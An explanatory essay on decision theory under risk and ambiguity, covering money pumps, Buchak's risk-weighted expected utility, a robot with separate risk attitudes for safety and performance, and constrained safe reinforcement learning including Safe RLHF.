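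In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Johanna Thoma challenges the inference from bad results to irrationality. Whether an agent has done badly depends on its ends. If its ends at each moment are whatever prospects it then prefers, it should work backward, and the sophisticated robot was right to pay. If its preferences at the start define its ends, it should have followed its original plan, and working backward was the mistake. Thoma objects that in a money-pump argument, the first standard is used to predict the payment and the second to condemn it. Gustafsson sees nothing wrong with using both, because they never conflict for an expected utility maximiser. On his view, preferences that force an agent to violate one of them are irrational.

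This dispute seems unlikely to be settled soon, and a uniformly pessimistic agent can reasonably cite it in its defense, but it helps the split agent much less. Machina and McClennen explain why an agent might keep to a good plan after part of it has become irrelevant, but the split agent's plan is to carry out g, which is worse on every branch of the tree. Planning to use g benefits nobody on either floor, whereas tossing the coin gave Benjamin a chance he wouldn't otherwise have had.

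Thoma's argument offers a slightly better defence. If an agent can value prospects in their own right, perhaps the robot values a high worst-case level of expected safety for its own sake, as well as any safety it actually produces. Then choosing g isn't a failure by its own standards. But the designer wanted the robot to be pessimistic so that it would produce better outcomes when the probabilities are unknown, and we give up that aim if we defend the robot this way.

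### Would advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Gustafsson doesn't claim that anyone is likely to meet these traders. The argument assumes there is no "rational luck", so preferences that would lead to a sure loss in some possible situation are irrational even if the situation never arises. But how often it arises matters a great deal to an AI designer.

Some writers on AI safety have used money pumps to predict what advanced AI will be like. They argue that agents can be exploited unless they act as if they maximise expected utility, and that highly capable systems will avoid exploitation and so will act this way. If this is right, the split agent will be temporary at most, because the pressure to become more capable would remove the split.

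The philosopher Adam Bales examines this argument in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025) and rejects it. One problem is that nobody has found a true money pump against agents that violate continuity. The closest case is an agent that pays a fixed fee to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of something bad, which isn't a sure loss. This gap in the argument doesn't protect the split agent, because its preferences are continuous.

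Bales mainly objects to the assumption that capable systems will avoid exploitation. Company boards compete fiercely and still decide by majority vote, which can produce intransitive preferences. A weakness in an agent's preferences does no harm unless it arises in practice, and a deliberate exploiter has to know about the weakness, want to use it, and be able to offer the right trades. People who take advantage of others usually rely on threats, economic power or false information, and these work against expected utility maximisers too.

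Removing the weakness also has drawbacks. Maximising expected utility exactly can require more computation than any real system has, and the effort might do more good elsewhere, such as in improving the system's grasp of finance. An AI that designs its own successor might also prefer to leave the weakness in. If the AI has intransitive preferences, a successor with transitive ones will sometimes pay for things that the AI itself doesn't want.

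Bales concludes that AI systems probably face some pressure to maximise expected utility. This pressure should be strongest in situations that a system often encounters and where exploitation is a serious risk.

Bales adds that we would learn little even from a correct prediction, because any behaviour maximises expected utility under some utility function. Someone who pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple may value each food most at a particular time. One could likewise describe the robot as enjoying carrying out g, but this would only mean that it has the wrong goals, since the designer specified what it should value.

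Savage's theorem implies nothing about what happens to agents that violate its axioms. Money-pump arguments are supposed to fill this gap, but in *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley objects that they rest on substantive assumptions that may well be false. Thornley focuses on the argument for completeness, where an agent with incomplete preferences might avoid a loss by declining trades between options it can't compare. The split agent can't use this defence, because it gives every act a score and so can compare any two.

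Pressure on the split agent could come from training as well as from trade with other agents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives two reasons to expect AI agents to maximise expected utility: theorems that derive such behaviour from axioms about preferences, and reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by giving its actions a numerical reward. For the robot, training looks like the stronger pressure. If the reward is total value, f earns 1 more than g in every episode, even with no trader involved, so training should gradually teach the robot to prefer f. It wouldn't learn this preference if the developers trained it to maximise the split agent's score.

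The larger losses require a trader. To take almost 6 units from the robot, the trader must know that it is pessimistic about safety and optimistic about performance, and must be able to change how both values depend on the floor. The robot must also have the authority to accept such a deal. The trader doesn't have to know the robot's range of probabilities, because it can find the limit by raising the fee until the robot refuses. Bales notes that an adversary with access to an AI's source code might find exploitation easier, and the code would reveal the robot's attitudes directly. The risk is small for a robot that carries parcels around one building and greater for software that negotiates with strangers all day.

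The robot can lose 1 unit even if nobody knows about its attitudes or gains from its mistake, because it will choose g whenever its ordinary options include a pair like f and g. Such pairs could be fairly common, since slowing down on a wet floor is a natural way to make safety constant by giving up some performance.

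## Does Buchak's defence of risk aversion cover value-specific attitudes?

Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) is one of the best-known defences of agents who don't maximise expected utility. Buchak argues that two rational people can agree about how good and how likely every outcome is and still rank the same gambles differently, because one gives more weight to what happens if things go badly. If that weight is up to the agent, perhaps it can choose one weight for safety and another for performance.

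Buchak's theory is about risk, not ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion and imprecise probabilities as separate challenges to expected utility theory. Buchak's agent has a single probability for every event and, like an expected utility maximiser, always bets on the event it thinks more likely, so it can't make the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn. A formula like Buchak's can produce those choices only if the weights attach directly to events instead of to probabilities, as in Schmeidler's early model of ambiguity aversion.

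### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, gives the example of someone choosing between a dull, stable job, with a utility of 4, and a job at a start-up:

| The start-up | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | 20% | 1 |
| Is moderately successful | 50% | 4 |
| Is very successful | 29% | 6 |
| Is amazingly successful | 1% | 7 |

One can calculate the start-up's expected utility in steps. The person gets at least 1 for certain, with an 80% chance of getting 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of a further 1. The total is 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01, so an expected utility maximiser narrowly prefers the start-up.

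Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, passes each of these chances through a risk function r before multiplying. With the possible utilities in order from u₁, the lowest, to uₙ, the highest:

score = u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(chance of at least uₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The function r never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If one person's r(p) is p², an 80% chance counts as 64% and a 30% chance as 9%, so the start-up scores 3.10 and the person takes the stable job. If another person's r(p) is the square root of p, the same chances count as 89% and 55%, and the start-up scores 4.88. Buchak calls the first person risk-avoidant and the second risk-inclined. If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility.

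Buchak proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms, strictly weaker than those for expected utility, acts as if they follow this rule. Their choices determine r and the probabilities uniquely, and the utilities up to the choice of zero and unit.

Buchak's argument for allowing different risk functions starts from the view that decision theory describes how an agent should pursue its ends. The agent has to value those ends, judge how likely each act is to achieve them, and also decide how much a benefit should count when it arrives in only some states. Buchak thinks a rational agent may count the benefit in proportion to its probability but doesn't have to. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, an article drawn largely from the book, Buchak says that to judge people who systematically violate expected utility theory, we first need to know what they are doing, and then ask whether it is a permissible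 way of taking means to their ends.

The main example is the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer A to B and C to D:

| Lottery | $0 | $1 million | $5 million | Score if r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% | 0.9901 |
| C | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.02 |
| D | 89% | 11% | 0% | 0.0121 |

No assignment of utilities makes both preferences maximise expected utility. If $0 has utility 0, preferring A to B requires 11% of the utility of $1 million to exceed 10% of the utility of $5 million, and preferring C to D requires the reverse. The scores in the table, which use utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three amounts, fit both preferences. People explain their choices by saying that A guarantees $1 million, while C and D will both probably pay nothing, so they might as well try for the bigger prize. Buchak's formula represents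 this reasoning by giving extra weight to the worse states.

Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that Buchak's view of means and ends limits the weights an agent can use. Improving any possible outcome of an act must count in the act's favour, though not necessarily in proportion to the outcome's probability, so r must always increase. An agent that looks only at the worst outcome breaks this requirement because it ignores improvements to every other outcome. Easwaran shows that an agent can meet the requirement by giving the worst outcome infinite weight while still giving some weight to the rest.

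### Does the theory describe anything new?

R. A. Briggs's review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists three responses to the Allais paradox. One can reject expected utility theory, call the usual choices irrational, or redescribe the options so that the choices fit the theory. Buchak rejects the theory, and critics have defended the other two responses.

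Richard Pettigrew develops the redescription in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014). He treats the same outcome as different when it comes from a different gamble, and gives it a new utility that includes the agent's attitude to risk. The new utility is the old one multiplied by the ratio of the outcome's weight in Buchak's formula to its probability. For a fair coin toss with r(p) = p², the better result has a weight of 25% and the worse one 75%, so the multipliers are 0.5 and 1.5. If winning has a utility of 10 and losing has 0, the new utilities are 5 and 0. Their average is 2.5, the same score Buchak's formula gives the gamble.

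Buchak replies that the new utilities don't give a stable ranking of outcomes. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we can add 10 to both of the old utilities without changing any preference. The old utilities are then 20 for winning and 10 for losing, but the new ones are 10 for winning and 15 for losing, which makes losing the better outcome. If there is any fact about which outcome the agent prefers, the new utilities can't represent it.

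Pettigrew also objects that a risk-avoidant agent's scores are bad estimates. Suppose a bet on heads and a bet on tails each pay 100 or nothing. An expected utility maximiser values each at 50, and the sum of the squared errors is 5,000 whichever way the coin lands. An agent with r(p) = p² values each at 25, and the sum is 6,250 either way. Buchak answers that the agent's estimates are dominated but its acts aren't, and that an act's score is meant to rank it, not to predict its result. She concedes that we can't regard such an agent as trying to estimate the values of acts accurately in the usual sense.

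The philosopher James Joyce thinks two irrational habits explain the usual Allais choices. People give losses too much weight compared with gains, and the wording of a problem affects what they regard as a loss. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, agrees that this may be true of some people, but cites evidence that others reason as the theory describes. In a 1968 experiment by MacCrimmon, 40% of subjects made the Allais choices, but 80% picked the argument for them as more logical than the argument against. That figure fell to 50% in a second experiment. In a 2003 study by Oliver, 14 of 38 people made similar choices about health, and seven of these explained both choices. Two gave extra weight to bad outcomes, two seemed to be reacting to losses, and three did both. The numbers are small, but Buchak needs only some people to choose as they do because they give extra weight to bad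 outcomes, since the argument is about whether that is a good reason.

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, question whether Buchak's theory fits the Allais choices. People want money for what it will do for them, and this is uncertain, so each amount of money is itself a gamble. Buchak's formula applies to final outcomes, so the agent has to consider all this background risk at once. Thoma and Weisberg replace the three Allais prizes with bell curves centred on utilities of 0, 1 and 2. If the curves have a spread of 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form r(p) = pˣ produces the Allais choices. At a spread of 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to 2.9 produce them, but the person must then be 99.99999999999% sure that life will go better with the million than without it.

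Buchak replies that the curves should be lopsided, since a million dollars mainly makes the worst lives less likely. With suitably lopsided curves and utilities centred on 0, 1 and 1.3, r(p) = p² gives the Allais choices at spreads of up to 0.17. Buchak also replies that people accept the thought experiment as stated and treat the amounts as final outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg answer in *No escape from Allais* that no real choice is safe, because a person's other plans can always go well or badly. Their objection weakens the Allais paradox as evidence for the theory but leaves open whether a rational agent may weight outcomes in this way.

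### What does a risk function cost the agent?

Expected utility maximisers never pay to avoid free information, but an agent with the Allais preferences might. Briggs makes this objection in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015). Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² can choose between lotteries A and B now, or first collect a small bonus and learn whether it is in the 11% of cases where the lotteries differ. In those cases, B offers a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which scores 1.65, against 1 for the sure million. The agent knows in advance that it would then choose B. Since it now prefers A, it refuses the information and the bonus, although accepting both and still choosing A would be better in every state.

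Buchak's reply depends on the earlier dispute about foresight and resolve. If an agent can commit itself to a plan, it takes the bonus and sticks to A. If it can't, no version of the agent can ever choose "the bonus and A", so it hasn't rejected an option it had. Buchak compares the agent's present and future selves to two people who each choose sensibly and get a result that neither likes. She accepts that anyone who thinks both that agents must work backward from their later choices and that losing out over time is irrational has to reject her theory.

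Briggs also points out that risk-weighted agents have trouble simplifying decisions. An expected utility maximiser can replace part of a gamble with that part's expected utility, but in Buchak's theory the value of a part can depend on the rest of the gamble. Briggs's example is a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a topping. Buchak shows that the agent can still evaluate the cursed cases separately, because they are all worse than every other case. It can't do this for the cases with a topping, which include both good and bad outcomes. Buchak doesn't regard this as a defect, because she thinks a part of an act has no fixed instrumental value apart from the whole.

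Joyce's second objection is about pairs of bets. Jacob's risk function is r(p) = p², and Jacob cares only about money. Jacob would pay at most 9 cents for a bet that pays $1 with a probability of 30%, since 0.3² = 0.09. Jacob would want at least 51 cents to take the other side and owe $1 in the same event, since −1 + 0.7² = −0.51. One bookmaker sells the bet for 10 cents, and a second will buy it for 50. If Jacob judges each offer alone, Jacob refuses both and misses the guaranteed profit of 40 cents from accepting both.

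Buchak answers that Jacob shouldn't judge the offers one at a time. If he knows both are coming, he should compare complete plans, and the best one is to accept both. Once he has the first bet, taking the other side cancels a risk instead of adding one, so he would do it for as little as 9 cents. If he doesn't know about the second bookmaker, he may miss the profit, but he never knowingly turns it down.

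When an agent faces many similar gambles, evaluating them as a package makes it less risk-averse about each one. With r(p) = p², an act's score equals the expected value of the worse of two independent tries at it, because the chance that both tries reach some level is the square of the chance that one does. A single coin toss for 10 or 0 therefore scores 2.5. But the total payoff from 100 independent tosses scores about 4.72 per toss, and the total from 10,000 scores about 4.97 per toss, close to the expected value of 5. So an agent that regards each small risk as one of many in its life should be nearly risk-neutral about it. This is a problem if the theory is supposed to justify everyday caution about small stakes.

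*Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) raises two more objections. An agent that is indifferent between two options seemingly shouldn't mind letting a coin choose between them. But an agent with r(p) = p² values both a sure 2.5 and a coin toss for 10 or 0 at 2.5, and values letting a second toss choose between them at only 1.875. The paper also objects that the theory doesn't let an agent's attitude to risk vary with the stakes, since r depends only on probabilities.

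### One risk function for each value

Suppose a fair coin decides whether the delivery robot's floor is dry, and the robot knows this. The robot uses the risk function r(p) = p² for safety and r(p) = √p for performance, then adds the two scores. As before, f gives 10 or 0 units of safety and a constant 5 of performance. Option g gives a constant 5 of safety and 9 or −1 of performance. So f's total is 1 higher whether or not the floor is dry.

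| Act | Safety score | Performance score | Sum | Total value with r(p) = p² | Total value with r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 12.07 |
| g | 5 | 6.07 | 11.07 | 6.5 | 11.07 |

The robot picks g, so it chooses a dominated act even though it knows every probability. It would have picked f if it had applied either risk function to total value.

Removing the ambiguity makes little difference because the risk functions have the same effect as the set of priors. On a fair coin, r(p) = p² gives the better state a weight of 25%, which is the same as taking the lowest expected value over probabilities from 25% to 75%. The square root gives the better state a weight of 71%, which is the same as taking the highest expected value over probabilities from 29% to 71%. The robot values a swing of 10 units at 2.5 in safety and at 7.07 in performance, so it will give up to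 4.57 units on either floor to move the swing into performance.

Choosing milder functions, or the same function for both values, doesn't solve the problem. Call the functions r₁ for safety and r₂ for performance, and take two events that can't both happen, with probabilities p and q. One act gives 1 unit of safety in the first event and 1 unit of performance in the second. Another act gives 1 unit of safety in either event. Their total values are the same in every state, so the robot must score them equally. Otherwise it would still prefer the higher-scoring act after losing a little in every state, which violates dominance. Therefore:

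r₁(p) + r₂(q) = r₁(p + q)

Setting p = 0 shows that r₁ and r₂ are the same function. That function must satisfy r(p) + r(q) = r(p + q) for all p and q, and the only increasing function with r(1) = 1 that does so is r(p) = p. So if both values can depend on events of any probability, a robot that applies a risk function to each value separately satisfies dominance only if it is risk-neutral about both.

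Known probabilities do help in one respect, because repetition averages out the luck of the coin. If the robot makes 100 deliveries, with a separate coin toss for each, and evaluates them as one package, f scores about 9.72 per delivery and g about 9.35. The robot now picks f, although it would still give up as much as 0.63 units per delivery to move a 10-unit swing from safety to performance. Repetition doesn't average out the original split agent's uncertainty, because the same unknown probability of a dry floor affects every delivery.

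### Does the defence extend to each end?

Many people seem to have value-specific attitudes to risk. A parent might avoid tiny risks to a child's health but take large ones with a career. If an agent may decide how to weigh a guaranteed benefit against a chance of a larger one, there is no obvious reason why it must weigh them the same way for all its ends. Armendt discusses the related question of whether a single risk function should apply to all of an agent's decisions in *On Risk and Rationality*.

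But Buchak's argument rules out the robot's rule. Moving from g to f improves the outcome on both floors, yet it lowers the score from 11.07 to 7.5. This breaks the requirement that every improvement count in an act's favour. Each half of the rule meets the requirement for its own value, since more safety always raises the safety score and more performance the performance score. But the agent pursues both values with one act, and Buchak's outcomes include everything the agent cares about.

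None of the usual reasons for a risk attitude favours g either. A cautious agent may care most about the worst outcome, which has a total value of 5 under f and 4 under g, and a bold agent may care most about the best outcome, which has a total value of 15 under f and 14 under g. Act f also has the higher average, and the gap between the best and worst outcomes is 10 for both acts.

The most promising way to extend the argument is to say that guaranteed safety is a global property of an act, and that Buchak allows agents to care about such properties. This would explain why the robot finds g attractive. But Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose an option when another available option is better in every state. Her replies to Briggs and Joyce try to show that risk-weighted agents needn't do this, not that it would be acceptable if they did.

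The reply to Joyce is particularly hard to reconcile with separate risk functions. Jacob avoids losing 40 cents by considering both bets together, because one cancels the risk in the other. If he had failed to do this, his excuse might have been that he didn't know about the second bookmaker. The robot has all the information about safety and performance in a single choice, but still evaluates them as though they were unrelated.

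A robot with one risk function can still be especially careful about injuries if they are among its worst outcomes. With r(p) = p², a 1% chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, almost twice its probability. A ruinous delay would get the same weight if it were the worst outcome instead, because the weight depends on how bad the outcome is overall, not on which value makes it bad.

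### When the risk attitudes belong to different people

The robot's problem also arises between people. Suppose the safety figures are Ann's welfare and the performance figures are Bob's, and that Ann has r(p) = p² while Bob has r(p) = √p. Ann prefers g, which gives her a sure 5 instead of a coin toss between 10 and 0. Bob also prefers g, which gives him a toss between 9 and −1 that he values at 6.07, while f gives him a sure 5. So both prefer g, although f gives them 1 more unit of welfare in total whichever way the coin lands.

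Simon Blessenohl's *Risk Attitudes and Social Choice* (2020) is about this conflict between respecting people's risk attitudes and statewise dominance. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, groups it with similar results by Nissan-Rozen and Bradley. Together they show that once people may depart from expected utility theory in different ways, the conflict affects even a planner who only adds up welfare. Cibinel points out that returning to expected utility theory isn't enough to avoid the conflict, because people who maximise expected utility can still differ in how much risk they accept with their own welfare.

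Cibinel thinks the mistake is to assume that only welfare matters when judging outcomes. Suppose one policy uses a fair coin to decide which of two people gets 10 units of welfare and which gets nothing, while a second policy gives each of them 5. Both people prefer the first policy if they like risk and the second if they dislike it. A planner who follows their preferences and respects dominance must therefore rank the outcome (10, 0) above (5, 5) if they like risk and below it if they dislike risk, although the welfare levels are the same in both cases. The ranking of outcomes has to depend on people's risk attitudes as well as their welfare. Cibinel shows that this solution also has a drawback, because the planner either fails to respect the value of welfare in at least one important way or gives some people's welfare priority because of their risk attitudes, even when no risk is involved.

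Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, find a conflict between three conditions they would like comparisons of well-being to meet. The comparisons should satisfy dominance, follow each person's own preferences between gambles, and ignore risk attitudes when nothing is uncertain. If risk attitudes don't affect how well off someone is in any particular state, dominance implies that they don't affect how well off someone is with a gamble. But then the comparisons can't follow the preferences of two people who rank the same gambles differently. This conflict arises even without adding up different people's welfare.

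Fleurbaey and Zuber show that if one gives up dominance, the only procedure left is to replace each gamble with the sure outcome that the person finds equally good, and then compare the sure outcomes. The robot does the same with its two values. Fleurbaey and Zuber find the results bizarre. Suppose Ann gets 10 or 0 on a coin toss, and Bob gets 9 or −1 on the same toss. The procedure counts Ann as worse off, because her equivalent sure outcome is 2.5 and Bob's is 6.07, even though she ends up with 1 more unit than him however the coin lands.

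There is a real case for choosing g for Ann and Bob. They have the same information, neither is making a mistake by Buchak's standards, and a planner who imposes f exposes Ann to a gamble she would refuse. Cibinel considers the principle of following unanimous preferences very hard to resist under these conditions. They also make the case for following unanimity stronger here than in the earlier examples of spurious unanimity, where people agreed only because they used different probabilities.

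That argument doesn't carry over to a robot's values, because values have no right to choose their own risks. Cibinel's solution doesn't carry over either. It would require saying that the robot's risk functions make g's outcome better than f's on at least one floor, but the designer has already decided how much each combination of safety and performance is worth.

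## What happens in algorithms that are optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety?

Machine learning researchers have built agents that resemble the split agent. These agents learn by trial and error, using the most favourable plausible estimate of reward and the least favourable plausible estimate of harm. Most of them look for the highest reward that keeps harm under a limit, rather than adding the two estimates together. This changes which of the earlier objections apply to them.

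### Reinforcement learning with a limit on harm

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which specifies the reward for each action in each state and the probabilities of the next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent tries to learn the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

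A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number for each action, which here measures harm. The agent's problem is then:

maximise expected total reward, subject to: expected total harm ≤ limit

Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 10 in the short corridor, with an expected harm of 0.2, and 7 in the long corridor, with no harm. If expected harm is limited to 0.12 per trip, the best policy is to take the short corridor on a random 60% of trips, for an expected harm of 0.12 and an expected reward of 8.8. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, explain that an agent may need to randomise like this if it has such a limit, but never otherwise.

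The limit applies to an average. A policy can satisfy it and still cause a lot of harm on a particular trip.

### What the optimism is for

An agent that doesn't know the rewards has to try things to find out. Suppose the robot knows that the long corridor gives a reward of 7 and no harm. In the short corridor, its average reward so far is 6 and its average harm is 0.10. After n trips, it could be wrong by up to 8/√n about the reward and 0.4/√n about the harm. The robot uses the highest plausible value for both, and the averages happen to stay the same as it gathers data:

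| Trips in the short corridor | Highest plausible reward | Highest plausible harm | Share of trips it now takes there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.30 | 40% |
| 25 | 7.6 | 0.18 | 67% |
| 100 | 6.8 | 0.14 | 0% |

At first the short corridor might be much better than the long one, so the robot uses it as often as the limit allows. As data accumulate, the robot's pessimistic estimate of the harm falls, and it uses the short corridor more. By the hundredth trip it knows that the reward is below 7, so it stops using the short corridor.

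A robot that was also pessimistic about reward would value the short corridor at 2 after four trips and never go back. If those trips were unlucky and the real average is 9, it would never find out. An optimistic robot corrects its mistakes because it goes where its estimate is too high and sees what reward it gets.

So the optimism is a way of collecting information, and it doesn't have to be a lasting attitude. It makes sense only if the agent can use what it learns. On the robot's last trip before its owners scrap it, there is no reason to assume the best about an unfamiliar corridor, but the split agent still does.

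Like optimism about reward, pessimism about harm fades with data, but its purpose is to prevent injuries while the agent is learning. Disappointing rewards during that period are acceptable because the agent gains information from them.

### How the two estimates work together

Efroni and colleagues studied algorithms that are optimistic about both reward and safety. One of them, OptCMDP, considers every environment that fits the data and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. It learns efficiently, but it can exceed the safety limit while learning. The proven bound on its total excess harm grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. For some faster variants, the researchers could prove only a weaker guarantee, in which a very safe episode can cancel out a harmful one.

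In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) describe an agent that starts in places known to be safe, expands the region it can certify as safe, and only then looks for reward inside that region. They tested it on real terrain data from Mars.

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, combined the two attitudes in one calculation. Before each episode, their algorithm does the following:

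1. It computes the average reward and harm of each action in each state, how often each next state followed, and a margin of error for each figure.
2. It adds a penalty to the harm of each action, so that rarely tried actions look more harmful.
3. It adds a bonus to the reward of each action, so that rarely tried actions also look more rewarding.
4. It considers every policy together with every set of transition probabilities within the margins, and picks the combination with the highest reward that keeps the inflated harm within the limit.

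If m is the margin for an action's reward or harm, t is the total margin for its next-state probabilities, and H is the number of steps in an episode, then:

penalty = m + H × t

bonus = (3H × m + H² × t) / (limit − harm of the baseline policy)

The baseline is a policy that the algorithm already knows to be safe. If the baseline's harm is close to the limit, the algorithm has little room to explore and needs a larger bonus to make up for its caution.

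Step 4 uses the same optimistic transition probabilities for reward and for harm. The pessimism comes entirely from the penalty, which is large enough to cover any harm these probabilities might understate. So an algorithm can be optimistic about one value and pessimistic about another without using different priors for the transitions.

Bura and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm uses keeps expected harm within the limit. Its total shortfall in reward relative to the best permitted policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a baseline whose exact harm is known. The algorithm uses only the baseline until its margins are small enough for step 4 to have a solution.

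In one of their simulations, a device plays media from a buffer that holds up to 20 packets. A fast service delivers a packet 90% of the time and a slow one 10%. The goal is to avoid an empty buffer while using the fast service for at most half of the ten steps on average. OptCMDP learned fastest but clearly exceeded this limit. DOPE and an earlier cautious method, OptPessLP, never exceeded it. But OptPessLP is optimistic only about reward, not about transitions, and it was still losing reward at a steady rate when DOPE's losses had begun to level off.

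*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses pessimistic estimates of harm but needs less prior knowledge than earlier work. It guarantees that the agent never exceeds the harm limit if the agent knows a strictly safe policy, even if it doesn't know how much harm that policy does. If the agent doesn't know such a policy, it may exceed the limit, but its total excess harm stays below a constant.

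### Robots and simulators

A robot with a camera cannot count its visits to each state. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) instead introduces LAMBDA, an algorithm that trains a neural network to predict what will happen and draws several plausible versions of the network, such as five. LAMBDA simulates a policy in each version, then takes the highest reward and the highest harm across all of them. The two figures can come from different versions, so this is very close to how the split agent evaluates an act.

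LAMBDA was tested on six tasks from Safety Gym, a simulator in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles. The limit was 25 units of harm per episode. At the end of training, LAMBDA was the only method within the limit on all six tasks. The others were CPO, a standard method for constrained problems, and versions of two popular algorithms, PPO and TRPO, modified to penalize harm. LAMBDA trained for one or two million steps, compared with at least ten million for the others. LAMBDA did not learn to push the box to its goal.

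When As and colleagues replaced the two extremes with an average over the sampled versions, the resulting policies were less safe and earned less. But LAMBDA did about as much harm during training as the other methods, and was safe only once it had finished learning.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious fallback policy, which may come from a simulator or old data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the harm done so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm that would follow if the robot took the action and then switched to the fallback. If the sum reaches the limit, the robot switches immediately. When planning, the algorithm gives a bonus for visiting situations where its predictions are uncertain.

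SOOPER was tested on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the fallback had trained on. It stayed within the limit throughout learning and earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit. Wendl and colleagues then trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car ended with about twice the fallback's reward and stayed within the limit throughout.

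Wendl and colleagues' proof assumes that the fallback is safe, that the dynamics are smooth with known bounds, and that the true dynamics lie within the model's margins of error. In their experiments, they estimated these margins from how much several neural networks disagreed. They found this reliable, but networks trained on the same data could all make the same mistake.

Pessimism about harm can also stop an agent from learning what is safe. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a maze with a short path, where a guard occasionally appears and causes great harm, and a longer path with a small fixed harm. When the guard was rare enough, a risk-averse agent took neither path, because it had overestimated the harm on the long one and never gathered the data to correct this. The paper's proposed agent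 uses low estimates of harm while exploring, and it found the long path. Exploring this way is reasonable in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that explores optimistically while controlling how much harm it does as it collects data. The tests included simulated driving. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025), the agent must also estimate the safety limit itself from experience. The paper's guarantee allows total violations to grow roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

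### Training a language model

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In a version called Safe RLHF, people judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately, and the language model maximises predicted helpfulness while keeping average predicted harm under a limit.

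*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) makes the limit on harm pessimistic. During training, the algorithm adds a margin to the average harm based on how much harm varies between responses. It then tests the trained model on prompts that were set aside and computes an upper bound on the model's average harm. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

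Suppose a model's average harm on 1,000 test responses is 0.05 below the limit, with a standard deviation of 1. The 95% upper bound on average harm is about 0.002 above the limit, so the model fails. If 2,000 responses gave the same average and standard deviation, the bound would be about 0.013 below the limit, and the model would pass.

Chittepu and colleagues tried the method on three models with between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They report that it produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods. The guarantee covers harm only as the learned harm model measures it, so the test will miss any kind of harm that the model misses. The guarantee also applies only to prompts like those in the test, and it relies on a statistical approximation that is accurate only for large samples.

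This method is not optimistic about reward, and making it so would probably be a mistake. DOPE can be optimistic because it observes the real reward of whatever it tries. In this method, the reward model stays fixed while the language model trains, so nothing would correct an estimate that was too high. Chittepu and colleagues penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, because maximising the learned reward without restraint tends to make responses worse.

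Later papers tighten the limit in other ways. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the trained model's whole distribution of harm with a reference model's, since an acceptable average can hide rare but severe harm. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy that runs during training to meet the limits, including those used only to explore.

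### Do these algorithms choose dominated acts?

The earlier argument against the split agent compared acts by total value. An agent with a limit doesn't trade safety against performance at a fixed rate, so the argument doesn't apply directly to it. Like the split agent, it never prefers an act that is worse for both values in every state.

Consider acts f and g again, on a floor that is dry with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The floor affects only f's safety (10 or 0) and g's performance (9 or −1), while f's performance and g's safety are both 5. Suppose expected safety must be at least 1. Both acts meet this limit, because their worst-case expected safety is 2 for f and 5 for g. The optimistic agent picks g because its expected performance could be as high as 7, compared with 5 for f.

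The split agent makes the same choice, but the robot's may be temporary. If the robot learns over many trips that the floor is dry half the time, g's expected performance is 4, and the robot switches to f. If the floor is dry 70% of the time, g's expected performance is 6, and the robot keeps g even though f's total value is higher by 1. The robot gives no credit for safety beyond the minimum, so a designer who wants more has to include it in the reward.

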